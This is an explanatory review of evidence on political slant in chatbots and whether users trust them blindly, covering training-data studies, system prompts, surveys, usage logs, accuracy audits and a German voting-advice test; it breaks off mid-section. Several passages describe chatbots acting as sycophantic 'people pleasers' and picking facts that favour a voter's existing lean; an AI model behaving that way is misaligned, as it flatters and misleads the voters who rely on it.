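# Do People Trust Chatbots Blindly on Politics? The Evidence on AI Persuasion and Political Choices

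## What blind trust means and how political influence is measured

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, run on large language models, which are statistical systems that produce text a fragment at a time from patterns in a vast body of earlier writing. Millions of people ask them political questions. They ask what a party would do about rents, whether a candidate's claim is true, and sometimes whom to vote for. Blind trust here means accepting a chatbot's political judgment without checking it, without noticing its slant, or without discounting it after learning of the slant. The worry about blind trust combines two questions, whether people scrutinise the answers and whether the answers change what people think and do, but evidence on one is often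 weak evidence on the other.

### Where a slant comes from

A slanted chatbot gives answers that favour one political side without disclosing it. The slant can arise in either of two training stages, even if nobody intended it. Developers first train a model on huge amounts of text (pretraining), then adjust it using example conversations and human preferences between competing answers (post-training).

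Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training text behind three openly documented model families. Most documents had no political leaning, but left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by a factor of between 1.7 and 6.3. Across eight policy issues, the balance of the documents closely matched the stance of the models' answers (a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match), though this is a correlation over few cases. In most models the match was there before any post-training. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, tested for a causal effect by giving an open model extra training on news scripted by the Chinese state. Its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable, and the shift was larger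 than when the extra text was ordinary Chinese-language web writing. Their checks of commercial models date from 2023 and 2024, but Messing, one of the paper's co-authors, has since found that newer models reproduce state-media phrases at higher rates.

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) report that models' political leanings seem to come from post-training. They asked seven small models, before and after post-training, which of two countries had acted more justifiably in an invented dispute. Before post-training, six of the models were close to neutral. Afterwards, six had shifted in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 shifted most, from near-neutral to favouring China at odds of about 18 to 1. These results only partly conflict with those of Ceron and colleagues, who studied domestic policy rather than disputes between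 countries. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that a forced choice may not reveal a preference that a model already has before post-training.

A provider can also slant a finished model, or make it more neutral, with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's words and that most users never see. Anthropic uses system prompts to include neutrality instructions in every conversation on Claude.ai, and has written that such a prompt "can make a substantial difference" to the answers. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under the successive prompts that xAI had used in 2025, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* recounts. By July 11 the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mainly on social issues, according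 to the passage that FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes, so a prompt can change answers quickly but not precisely. The version of Grok that businesses can buy without these instructions gave much more neutral answers. Companies also don't always control the prompt. In May 2025, after Grok had spent hours bringing up "white genocide", xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, in a statement that 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reprints.

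The last route is retrieval. Many chatbots search the web and write their answers from the pages they find. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, gave models one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning article on the same event and traced which facts reached the answer. The models repeated slanted selections of fact from some sides more than from others. Larger or newer models did no better, though the side that gained most changed between model generations. Human judges agreed only moderately on which facts counted as slanted, so the measure is rough. An answer can be slanted in this way even if every fact in it is true. Researchers can also produce this kind of slant on purpose. The chatbot built for the experiment in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) searched only news sites of a chosen political leaning and linked to real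 articles from at least three of them in each reply.

### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

Engineers studied misplaced trust in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots existed. *Trust in automation*, a review of that research by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose. Reliance is a behaviour; a person relies on a chatbot by acting on its output, whether or not they say they trust it.

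How much people say they trust an adviser does not always match how much they rely on it. People rely on tools they half distrust because doing so saves time, and they praise advisers whose advice they then ignore. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants decide on a donation after talking with a chatbot, after talking with another person, or with no advice. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, and also as more sycophantic, meaning readier to agree and flatter. Their donations did not differ across the three conditions. A survey of whether people trust chatbots on politics therefore doesn't show what they do with the answers, whichever way most people respond. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reach the same conclusion about trust questionnaires in *From Trust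 to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice.

Over-reliance means relying on a chatbot more than its accuracy or fairness warrants, while under-reliance means rejecting good advice. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the source's reliability. Lee and See add that trust can respond too weakly, so that a large drop in quality produces only a small drop in trust. They also add that trust can be more or less specific. For example, a voter might sensibly trust a chatbot on the registration deadline and distrust it on which party deserves to win.

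Over-reliance is easy to identify when a question has a known correct answer. For example, a doctor who follows a wrong diagnosis has over-relied. Some political questions have such an answer, such as what a manifesto promises, but others don't, such as whether the promise is a good one. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note this problem in every field where people take advice on matters of judgment. Researchers who study political chatbots can partly get around it by biasing the chatbots deliberately. If they instruct one chatbot to lean left and another to lean right, and each moves its users in its own direction, at least one group did not receive a fair account.

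### Three tests of blind trust

The definition of blind trust yields three things that a study can look for.

Blind trust can mean following a chatbot's answer without verifying it. To measure this, Ibrahim and colleagues recommend recording whether people click on sources and ask follow-up questions, and planting errors to see who catches them. But not clicking on a source doesn't necessarily show blind trust, because the user may already know the subject or may not care enough to be influenced either way.

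One sign of blind trust is failing to notice a chatbot's political slant. To measure this, a researcher can ask users afterwards whether the chatbot leaned left or right and compare their answers with the chatbot's instructions. Some users do notice. Fortune (2025) reported in July 2025 that Grok users had complained that its answers had turned to the right, though such complaints show little about how many others missed the change.

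Discounting means giving a chatbot's answer less weight after learning that it is slanted. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes the standard test of whether trust is appropriate: vary how trustworthy a tool is and measure whether people's reliance changes with it. For politics, researchers can tell a random half of users about the slant and see whether their views shift less than those of the other half.

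People can pass one test of blind trust and fail another. Someone may recognise that a chatbot is partisan and still change their mind after using it, while someone who never opens a source may dismiss the answer.

### Weight of advice

The discounting test needs a number for how far a person follows advice. Psychologists have one. The participant gives a first answer, sees the advice, and answers again. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, use the usual formula:

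weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a voter puts her support for a new tax at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. A chatbot recommends 80, and she revises her answer to 50. She has moved 10 of the 40 points between her first answer and the chatbot's recommendation, so the weight of advice is 10/40, or 0.25. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it in full.

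In experiments with human advisers, people typically move 30 to 35 percent of the way toward the advice. On factual estimates that is too little, because averaging one's own guess with that of a randomly chosen person (a weight of 0.5) tends to be more accurate. Whether a high weight shows over-reliance therefore depends on how good the advice was.

The measure depends on recording people's first answers. Without them, if a voter and a chatbot both favour the tax, researchers can't tell whether the voter followed the chatbot or already agreed with it. For yes-or-no questions, researchers use a cruder measure called the switch fraction, which is the share of occasions on which people drop their initial answer for the adviser's. Neither measure fits open-ended conversations well, because a chatbot that discusses immigration for ten minutes seldom gives a number that people could move towards.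 Most political experiments therefore report how far opinions shifted.

### Too much trust or too little: the older findings

Research on automated advice has produced evidence of both failings, under three names.

Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's cues instead of staying vigilant oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers errors of omission (the machine misses a problem and so does the person) and of commission (the person follows a wrong instruction). Lee and See mention the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours with a faulty navigation system before it ran aground. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that, compared with having no software support, correct computer alerts cut participants' prescribing errors by 58.8 percent and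 incorrect ones raised them by 86.6 percent.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to avoid a machine's advice even when it is better than human judgment. The term comes from experiments that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published in 2015. Participants who had not seen the algorithm make mistakes chose it more often than a human forecast, but those who had seen its mistakes turned against it. Logg and colleagues complain that later writers use the term too broadly.

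Logg and colleagues named the third pattern algorithm appreciation. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then showed everyone the same advice, 163 pounds. Half read that the advice came from an algorithm, and half read that it came from other people. The average weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm group and 0.30 for the other group. The preference for the algorithm shrank when people had to choose between an algorithm and their own estimate. National security professionals gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

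Whether people prefer or avoid AI depends on the task. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results on consumers and found a slight average aversion to AI, which varied with the subject and even with the word researchers used for the system. Another analysis, summarised by MIT Sloan, pooled more than 160 studies and found that people prefer AI where they think it is more capable than humans and the task needs no personal tailoring. Summarising five manifestos fits that description, but choosing among them fits it much less well, so the older work gives no firm prediction for political advice.

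### How experiments isolate influence

People who ask chatbots about politics differ from people who don't in age, interest and many other ways, so a difference in their views may not be due to the chatbot. Researchers therefore randomly assign participants to talk to a slanted chatbot or join a control group. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, and a debate or scandal during the study affects both. The difference between the groups' views afterwards is the persuasion effect. Comparing the slanted chatbot with no conversation measures the effect of the whole encounter, while comparing it with a neutral chatbot isolates the effect of the slant. In everyday settings, some people never use the chatbot they were given, so researchers have to adjust their calculations.

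A researcher who measures twenty outcomes can nearly always find one that changed. Preregistration keeps researchers from picking that outcome afterward, because they publish their hypotheses, exclusions and analyses before seeing the data. Logg and colleagues did not preregister their photograph experiment, but this is less of a concern because they found the same preference in later, preregistered experiments.

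Studies measure political influence in three units. The first is points on a scale, often from 0 to 100. If average support for a policy is 55 in the control group and 60 in the treated group, the effect is 5 points. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the gap by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the answers spread. In the photograph experiment, the gap was 0.15 and the SD was about 0.36, which gives an effect of 0.42 SD. A 5-point gap is 0.2 SD if opinions are widely spread, with an SD of 25, but 0.5 SD if they are close together, with an SD of 10. For choices, such as whether to sign a petition, the unit is the percentage point. If the share of participants who sign rises from 40 to 44 percent, the effect is 4 percentage points. This is also a 10 percent increase, and headlines sometimes use that larger figure. All three units describe averages,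 so a 5-point effect may mean that everyone moved 5 points or that one person in ten moved 50.

### Opinions, intentions and votes

Lee and See borrow a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behaviour. A change at one step may not carry through to the next. A conversation might make a voter more favourable to rent control without changing which party she supports, because rent is one of many influences on her choice, along with habit, the candidates and what her family thinks. She might tell a researcher that she now intends to vote for the other side, then change her mind again before the election or stay at home. And since ballots are secret, researchers mostly have to rely on what she tells them about how she voted. An effect on opinion is therefore an uncertain guide to an effect on votes, and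 the usual guess is that the effect on votes is smaller.

Being persuaded does not prove blind trust. A voter who learns from a chatbot that a policy costs twice what she had supposed, finds the figure credible and changes her mind has used evidence as people are meant to. If a leaflet with the same figure would have moved her just as far, trust in chatbots played no special part. Blind trust can also occur without persuasion. A user who accepts a slanted answer without question because it matches what he already thought shows no persuasion effect, and researchers cannot calculate his weight of advice when his first answer equals the advice. To call an effect blind trust, a study has to show both that opinions shifted and that people failed to check the answer, notice its flaws or discount it.

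## Surveys and usage records: who asks chatbots about politics

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,273 US adults from October 12 to 18, 2026, two to three weeks before the midterm elections. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that about half of American adults now use chatbots, but only 8 percent were using them for information about the elections.

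According to a local news site's summary of the survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76 percent of those users looked for candidates' positions, 71 percent checked things they had heard or read, and 65 percent looked up candidates' lives and careers. Forty percent asked about practical matters such as registration and polling places, and 40 percent wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for.

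The last group matters most for blind trust, and it is small. Forty percent of the 8 percent who used chatbots for election information is about 3 percent of adults, or about 8 million people in a country of roughly 270 million adults. Pew's sample contained only 427 of these users, so the 40 percent has a margin of error of 5.7 points and could be anywhere from 34 to 46 percent. The 8 percent is uncertain too, so the share of adults who sought suggestions on how to choose is probably between 2 and 4 percent. Fewer probably asked a chatbot to name a candidate, because "how to choose" also covers voters who want a list of issues to compare.

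Pew surveys members of a standing panel, and 88 percent of those it approached answered. The response rate falls to 3 percent after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. Pew weights the answers to match the population on age and other characteristics, but this can't fully correct for whatever makes some people willing to answer surveys month after month.

### Broader questions, larger numbers

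Pollsters who ask about politics in general find many more users. In March 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked 1,000 US adults why they used chatbots to inform themselves about politics. *Views on AI in elections* (Verasight, 2026) reports that 56 percent said they never did, so 44 percent do at least occasionally. That 44 percent includes people who ask a chatbot what a tariff is, whom Pew's 8 percent does not count.

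Voters' predictions of their own behaviour fall in between. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election*, from the newsletter caucusai (2026), describes a May 2026 Change Research poll of 1,892 registered voters. Fifteen percent said they were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68 percent for news articles and 62 percent for conversations with friends, family or colleagues.

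In Pew's October survey, 11 percent of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4 percent of those 50 and older. Undecided voters seem to use them less than voters who have made a choice. In the Change Research poll, 9 percent of people undecided about the congressional election expected to consult a chatbot, compared with 15 percent of those voting Democratic and 17 percent of those voting Republican. This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that people without a preference let a chatbot decide for them. But undecided voters were also less likely to use every other source on the list, so they may not be avoiding chatbots in particular.

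Verasight found that 63 percent of people would not be comfortable using a chatbot to decide which candidate to vote for, with little difference between Republicans (59 percent) and Democrats (63 percent). The other 37 percent would be comfortable, which is more than ten times the share Pew found looking for such suggestions in October. Discomfort therefore can't be the only reason the practice is rare, since many people who would be comfortable doing it were not doing so in October.

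### News from chatbots, and who trusts it

People also come across political information in the news, which more of them now get from chatbots. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports a Pew survey from August 2026 in which 15 percent of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9 percent a year earlier. Most of the growth was in occasional use. Only 3 percent got news from them often, 65 percent never did, and 1 percent preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news.

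Among people who ever get news from chatbots, 57 percent said they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes. This suggests that many people keep using a source they think is sometimes wrong. The figure is not a reliable measure of vigilance, because people can report only the errors they notice or believe they notice. A user who believed everything would say that errors were rare, and so would a user whose chatbot was accurate.

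For other countries, the broadest evidence comes from the annual Digital News Report, for which YouGov surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets (Reuters Institute, 2026). Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports that 10 percent used chatbots for news weekly, up from 7 percent in 2025. Only 1 percent called AI their main source. Use was highest among the young, people extremely interested in news, and people at both political extremes (16 percent on the far left, 15 percent on the far right), so many of these users already follow politics closely and have other sources to compare. The national figures given by Press Gazette range from 14 percent in South Korea and 12 percent in Greece to 6 percent in the United States and 4 percent in Britain. The American figure is lower than Pew's because it counts weekly use.

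Trust in these answers is low. Across the countries surveyed, 20 percent of people trusted news from AI chatbots, while 37 percent trusted most news most of the time. In Britain, only 6 percent trusted chatbots' answers. But the 20 percent average mostly reflects the views of non-users, who make up about nine-tenths of the sample. 44 percent of chatbot users expressed trust, compared with 17 percent of non-users.

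A survey taken at a single moment can't show whether people who already trust chatbots are the ones who start using them or whether good experiences build trust. The Reuters Institute favours the first explanation, at least in part. Trust and use go together more closely for chatbots than for social media, and the institute suggests this is because people open a chatbot deliberately, whereas they come across news on social media while doing something else. Either way, more than half of users did not express trust in the chatbots they used. People rely on chatbots without necessarily trusting them, as they did with the automated advisers that psychologists studied earlier.

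Americans distrusted AI tools before the recent growth in use. In a 2024 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, reported by Fortune (2024), about two-thirds of US adults had little or no confidence that AI tools give reliable, factual information. The 2026 Change Research poll compared AI tools with a weak competitor, the candidates themselves, and asked which give more accurate information about candidates. Thirty-six percent chose the candidates, 14 percent chose AI, 14 percent rated them equal and 36 percent said neither was accurate.

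### AI answers that nobody asked for

These questions all concern chatbots that people choose to open, but search engines now also place AI-written summaries above their results. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77 percent of US adults see them at least sometimes. An earlier Pew report, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that six in ten say they read them. Since 62 percent of voters in the Change Research poll expected to use Google to learn about candidates, the summaries could reach far more voters than chatbots do.

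It is unclear how many of those searches produce a summary. Google turns the feature off for some news queries, especially about breaking stories, but leaves it on for background questions. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) reports that searchers who got a summary in March 2025 clicked on fewer links. Voters who read these summaries may not think of themselves as asking AI about politics, so Pew's 8 percent is best read as measuring deliberate use.

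### What the companies' records show

Usage records don't depend on anyone's memory. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week. In the United States, 5.75 percent of conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 percent were specifically about elections or voting. Requests to be told whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01 percent, or around 25 conversations if the whole sample were American.

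Three percent of adults and 0.01 percent of conversations can both be right, because they are shares of different things. Suppose that 100 chatbot users hold 200 conversations each over an autumn, or 20,000 in all, mostly about work, homework and recipes. Fifteen of them, the share of chatbot users that Pew found, ask about the election in seven conversations each. Those 105 conversations are about 0.5 percent of the total, close to Anthropic's figure. If six of the fifteen ask once for help in choosing, then 6 percent of the users have asked for help with their vote, but in only 0.03 percent of the conversations.

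The example still gives a figure three times Anthropic's 0.01 percent. Definitions probably explain some of the remaining gap, since Anthropic counted requests about whom or what to vote for, while Pew's respondents could have meant any suggestion about how to choose. Timing may also explain some of it, because Anthropic's sample covers a single week that ended several weeks before the vote. The two groups of people also differ, as Gottfried and colleagues found that 44 percent of US adults use ChatGPT and one in ten or fewer use Claude.

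The share of conversations counted as political depends on the definition, even within one company's data. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, from the newsletter freesystems (2026), used figures Anthropic released for April and May 2026, which sort conversations by their main subject. Politics accounted for about half a percent of American conversations, about the same as home furnishing. Anthropic's 5.75 percent is more than ten times higher, largely because it includes any conversation that touches on a political or social issue.

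Elections bring people to chatbots with political questions. In the eight states that held primaries in May and had enough data for comparison, the political share rose from about 0.4 to 0.5 percent between April and May. It barely changed in 22 states with later primaries. Eight states is a small sample, but when freesystems repeated the comparison for 210 topics, only two grew more than politics. The rise in November was far steeper. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10 percent of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics and more than 5 percent concerned elections or voting. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that election-related activity was just over 1 percent of use across the company's products in the weeks before the 2024 presidential election.

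Most people wanted information. In the spring data, nearly half of political conversations produced an explanation, and only 3 percent ended in advice or a recommendation. After the midterms, Anthropic found that requests for help deciding how to vote were much more common for judicial races and ballot measures. Voters have less news coverage of those contests to check a chatbot's answer against, so a slanted answer might influence them more there than in a Senate race.

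Anthropic makes Claude, so it has an interest in showing that people use it sensibly. Outsiders can analyse the totals it releases, as the newsletter freesystems did, but they can't read the conversations or check how the company sorted them. Small shares also don't prove that influence is small. The newsletter recalls that Facebook's executives used to point out that political content was only about 6 percent of what users saw, but this did little to reassure people worried about its effect on elections.

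### Two voters

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. At first he wasn't sure whether to bring up his guiding principles, and the chatbot replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare candidates by criteria he chose. He told it that he usually votes Republican, except when the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement. When he raised immigration in the Senate race, it listed the record of the incumbent, Shelley Moore Capito, but gave him far less about her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, explaining that it had found less detail about her.

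Johnson told NPR that "ChatGPT is just kind of a people pleaser," but he still uses it. It is unclear from his account whether he gives its answers less weight as a result. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might pick out facts that favour the side a voter already leans towards: "So you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world." A survey that asked only which candidate people preferred before and after using a chatbot would not detect that added confidence.

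The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Taylor, a Los Angeles voter who calls herself a liberal Democrat, asked Claude for progressive voter guides and for strategic voting options in the mayoral primary. She wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the top two places. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than for Nithya Raman, a member of the City Council. Taylor had chosen the goal herself and asked the chatbot for the tactics. Bass and Raman both finished ahead of Pratt, so the result doesn't show whether the advice was good. Journalists look for people with a story to tell, so neither case shows how common such conversations are.

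### Checking and changing one's mind

Surveys are a poor way to find out whether people verify what a chatbot tells them. The Reuters Institute warns that people misremember such habits and tend to give the answer that sounds responsible. In the 27 countries where it asked, 4 percent of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. That is somewhat under half of the 9 percent who used chatbots for news. Among people who click through, chatbot users were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they did so to verify the news or learn about its source.

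Browsing records give partial evidence of how often people get voting information from chatbots. The Shorenstein Center's *Where People Saw Voting Information for the 2026 Elections* (2026) tracked the desktop browsing of 2,462 US adults in the nine weeks before the midterms. Three-quarters visited a generative AI service, but only 5 percent encountered terms about how or where to vote while using one, compared with 47 percent on social media. About 1 percent or less of the encounters on AI services led to a government page with voting information within five minutes, while nearly one in four deliberate searches for voting information did.

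The rate was just as low for social media and news sites, so the apparent failure to check isn't specific to chatbots. Much of the difference probably comes from what people wanted, since someone who searches for a polling place is already looking for an official page. The researchers also couldn't see activity on phones or in apps. They tracked terms about voting procedures rather than claims about candidates, so their measure would miss a user who compared a chatbot's account of a candidate with a newspaper's.

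It is even harder to learn from surveys whether the answers changed anyone's mind. A voter can't tell whether a chatbot changed her vote unless she knows how she would have voted without it. She may credit the chatbot with a decision she had already made, or forget where she learned the fact that decided her vote. She also can't report a slant she didn't notice. And because most of the public is uncomfortable with chatbots helping people choose a candidate, some voters who got such help may prefer not to say so.

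### Chatbots as fact-checkers

Checking claims is one of the most common reasons people give for asking chatbots about politics. By Pew's figures, nearly 6 percent of all adults used a chatbot for this reason during the 2026 campaign, almost twice as many as wanted help choosing how to vote. Verasight found that 24 percent of adults use chatbots to fact-check things they have seen online or heard from someone. Across the markets the Reuters Institute surveyed, a third of those who use chatbots for news have asked one to judge how reliable a news source is. This use ranks especially high in places with little press freedom, such as Turkey and Hong Kong, and in some where trust in news is low, such as Hungary and Romania.

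People who ask a chatbot to check a political claim have doubted a politician, a post or a newspaper enough to look into it, so they are not credulous in general. But they let the chatbot settle the question, at least for the moment, and they may trust it because they doubt everyone else. A slanted verdict could then do more harm than a slanted opinion, because the user believes the claim has been checked and sees no need to check it again.

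Using a chatbot this way can still be sensible. If it is more accurate than the viral post being checked, the user ends up better informed, and trusting it more than the post is calibrated trust. Accuracy tests can measure how often the chatbot is more accurate. None of these surveys asked users whether they would question the chatbot's answer as readily as they questioned the post.

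## Audits: what political judgments chatbots give

Researchers audit deployed chatbots to find out how often their political answers are wrong or slanted. They ask a chatbot the same questions many times and grade its answers. Audits help show whether people have good reason to trust those answers, but they can't show whether voters would read, believe or act on them.

### How an audit works

Auditors must choose which questions to ask and how to access the chatbot. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) took its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, to match what voters type. Querying a model directly through a programming interface is inexpensive, but the public uses apps and websites, where the company adds its own instructions and can switch models. The version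 tested can affect the answers. For example, the business version of Grok gave more neutral answers than the public one.

Auditors have to ask a chatbot each question several times, each time in a fresh conversation, because the wording of an answer is partly random and earlier messages can influence it. Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III, who are studying chatbots' election answers, were still working out how to analyse such data rigorously when they spoke to Hsu for *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*. They thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias, though Berinsky said voters should be wary of treating AI as a neutral source.

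The hardest step in an audit is grading the answers, which requires a benchmark. An auditor can check a registration deadline against the official record, and a claim about which party best fits a voter against a list of the parties' positions. No agreed benchmark exists for whether a president did the country good, so an auditor can measure only whether a chatbot's answers to that question are consistent.

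### Facts about voting and candidates

Innovating for the Public Good, an American organisation, commissioned the consultancy Dewey Digital to collect 151,872 answers from seven services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI summaries. The questions covered voting rules and every candidate in 63 close races of the 2026 midterms. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote contained outdated or inaccurate information, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Across all questions, 5.1 percent of answers contained a clear factual error.

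On voting questions, Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. A voter with calibrated trust would therefore trust some chatbots much more than others on this subject, but surveys that ask about trust in "AI chatbots" can't show whether people do. The chatbots refused, returned an error or gave no answer to 32 percent of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English.

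Another audit found a much higher error rate. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on many news topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI tested different chatbots on different questions several months earlier, so the difference between its 36 percent and the 5 percent found in October doesn't measure how much chatbots improved. Forum AI also found that 90 percent of election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but that figure includes factually correct answers with poorly chosen sources.

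An error rate is also hard to interpret without a comparison. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists asked chatbots about false stories from foreign influence campaigns, and the chatbots correctly debunked them about three-quarters of the time. Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy, told NPR that a teacher whose students did that well with a search engine would be "ecstatic." Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a year earlier he would have recommended a web search over a chatbot, but that the tools are becoming more accurate. He also said that most voters won't spend hours in a county clerk's office researching their options. Using a chatbot for factual questions is therefore not over-reliance in itself, though accepting a deadline from one without checking it may be.

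### Scoring four administrations

Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, tested matters of judgment instead, using five chatbot configurations through their ordinary consumer interfaces: Mistral, Gemini Flash, Claude Sonnet, and Claude Opus at two effort settings. Twice a day for 30 days, ending in mid-October 2026, each one scored 40 actions of the last four presidential administrations and 15 hypothetical reforms, for a total of 16,500 judgments. For the presidential actions, Vasilyev asked the chatbots to rate the effect on Americans' long-term flourishing over 50 years, from −5 to +5, relying on empirical evidence rather than political judgment.

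The five configurations gave similar answers. When two of them scored the same action on the same day, one rated it beneficial and the other harmful in 4.3 percent of cases, and their scores differed by more than one point in 12 percent. All five ranked the administrations in the same order, with average scores of +2.65 for Obama, +2.04 for Biden, −0.67 for Trump's first term and −2.95 for his second.

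The data can't show whether that ranking means the chatbots are accurate, as a Democrat might conclude, or slanted, as a Republican might. Vasilyev stresses that robust scores are not necessarily correct, because there is no reference answer to check them against and because models that learned from similar text may share the same errors.

Parts of the design may have increased the agreement. Claude Opus 5 helped select the 40 actions, and three of the five configurations were versions of Claude. Vasilyev also didn't test whether naming the administration affected the scores. If a chatbot scored the same tariff differently under another president's name, its score would reflect the president rather than the policy.

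Vasilyev advises people to check important judgments with more than one chatbot and on more than one day. This protects them against a stray answer or a temporary fault, but not against a slant that the chatbots share. A voter who compared Gemini's verdict on Trump with Claude's might feel surer of the answer, even though the two chatbots were likely to agree anyway.

### Which way the answers lean

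Most researchers who give political questionnaires to models find that the answers lean left of centre. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used role-play instead, because a model that avoids a direct political question may still take a position inside a story. The study put eight models through 20 scenarios, such as a friend reacting to their city becoming a sanctuary for immigrants, and raised the pressure to take a side over four stages. Three models, one each from the Grok, GPT and Claude families, graded the responses from −100 (right) to +100 (left), so Claude was both a test subject and a judge. Seven of the eight models averaged between about 25 and 39. Grok averaged −8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that this average was not reliably different from zero.

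These scores exaggerate the lean to the left. Khetan and Khetan also gave the grading models a deliberately balanced response, which scored an average of 15.5 rather than 0. If 15.5 is the true midpoint, the seven models lean left by roughly 9 to 23 points, and Grok leans right by about 23.

Grok's place on the political spectrum depends on the test. Digital Trends describes a newspaper's comparison in which Grok gave more right-leaning answers than other chatbots but still presented left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones. Arya, which Gab markets to Christian conservatives, also frequently gave left-leaning answers. A user who assumes that a chatbot shares its owner's politics could therefore correct for bias in the wrong direction.

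A chatbot's general lean also doesn't reliably predict the advice a voter would get, so researchers have to ask it directly which party it recommends. Earlier studies that Vasilyev reviews found that models' positions change when they can answer freely instead of choosing from fixed options, and that their abstract positions don't predict how they vote on actual referendums.

### Gemini's advice to 6,022 German voters

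Many Europeans already use voting advice applications, websites that match a voter's answers on policy questions to parties' positions by a published method. Germany's best known is the Wahl-O-Mat. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) tested whether an ordinary chatbot model could do the same job.

Atkinson and Saproza used data from 6,022 people who voted in Germany's 2025 federal election and answered a survey afterwards. The respondents placed themselves on a scale from 1 to 11 on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate change, and rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. The researchers gave each person's six numbers to Google's Gemini 3 Flash, without their age, education or party loyalty, and asked which party should get that person's vote.

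To judge the advice, they measured congruence, which is how closely a party's positions match a voter's:

congruence with a party = −Σ (importance of issue × |voter's position − party's position|)

The Σ sums the products over the three issues. A perfect match scores 0, and every disagreement lowers the score, especially on issues the voter cares about. The table shows the calculation for an invented voter and two invented parties.

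| | Taxes | Immigration | Climate | Congruence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter's position (importance) | 4 (3) | 8 (5) | 6 (2) | |
| Party A | 5 | 10 | 8 | −(3×1 + 5×2 + 2×2) = −17 |
| Party B | 7 | 8 | 9 | −(3×3 + 5×0 + 2×3) = −15 |

Party A is closer to the voter by total distance, at 5 points versus 6 for Party B. But Party B has the higher congruence because it agrees with her exactly on immigration, the issue that matters most to her. If she had voted for A and Gemini recommended B, following the advice would have raised her congruence by 2 points.

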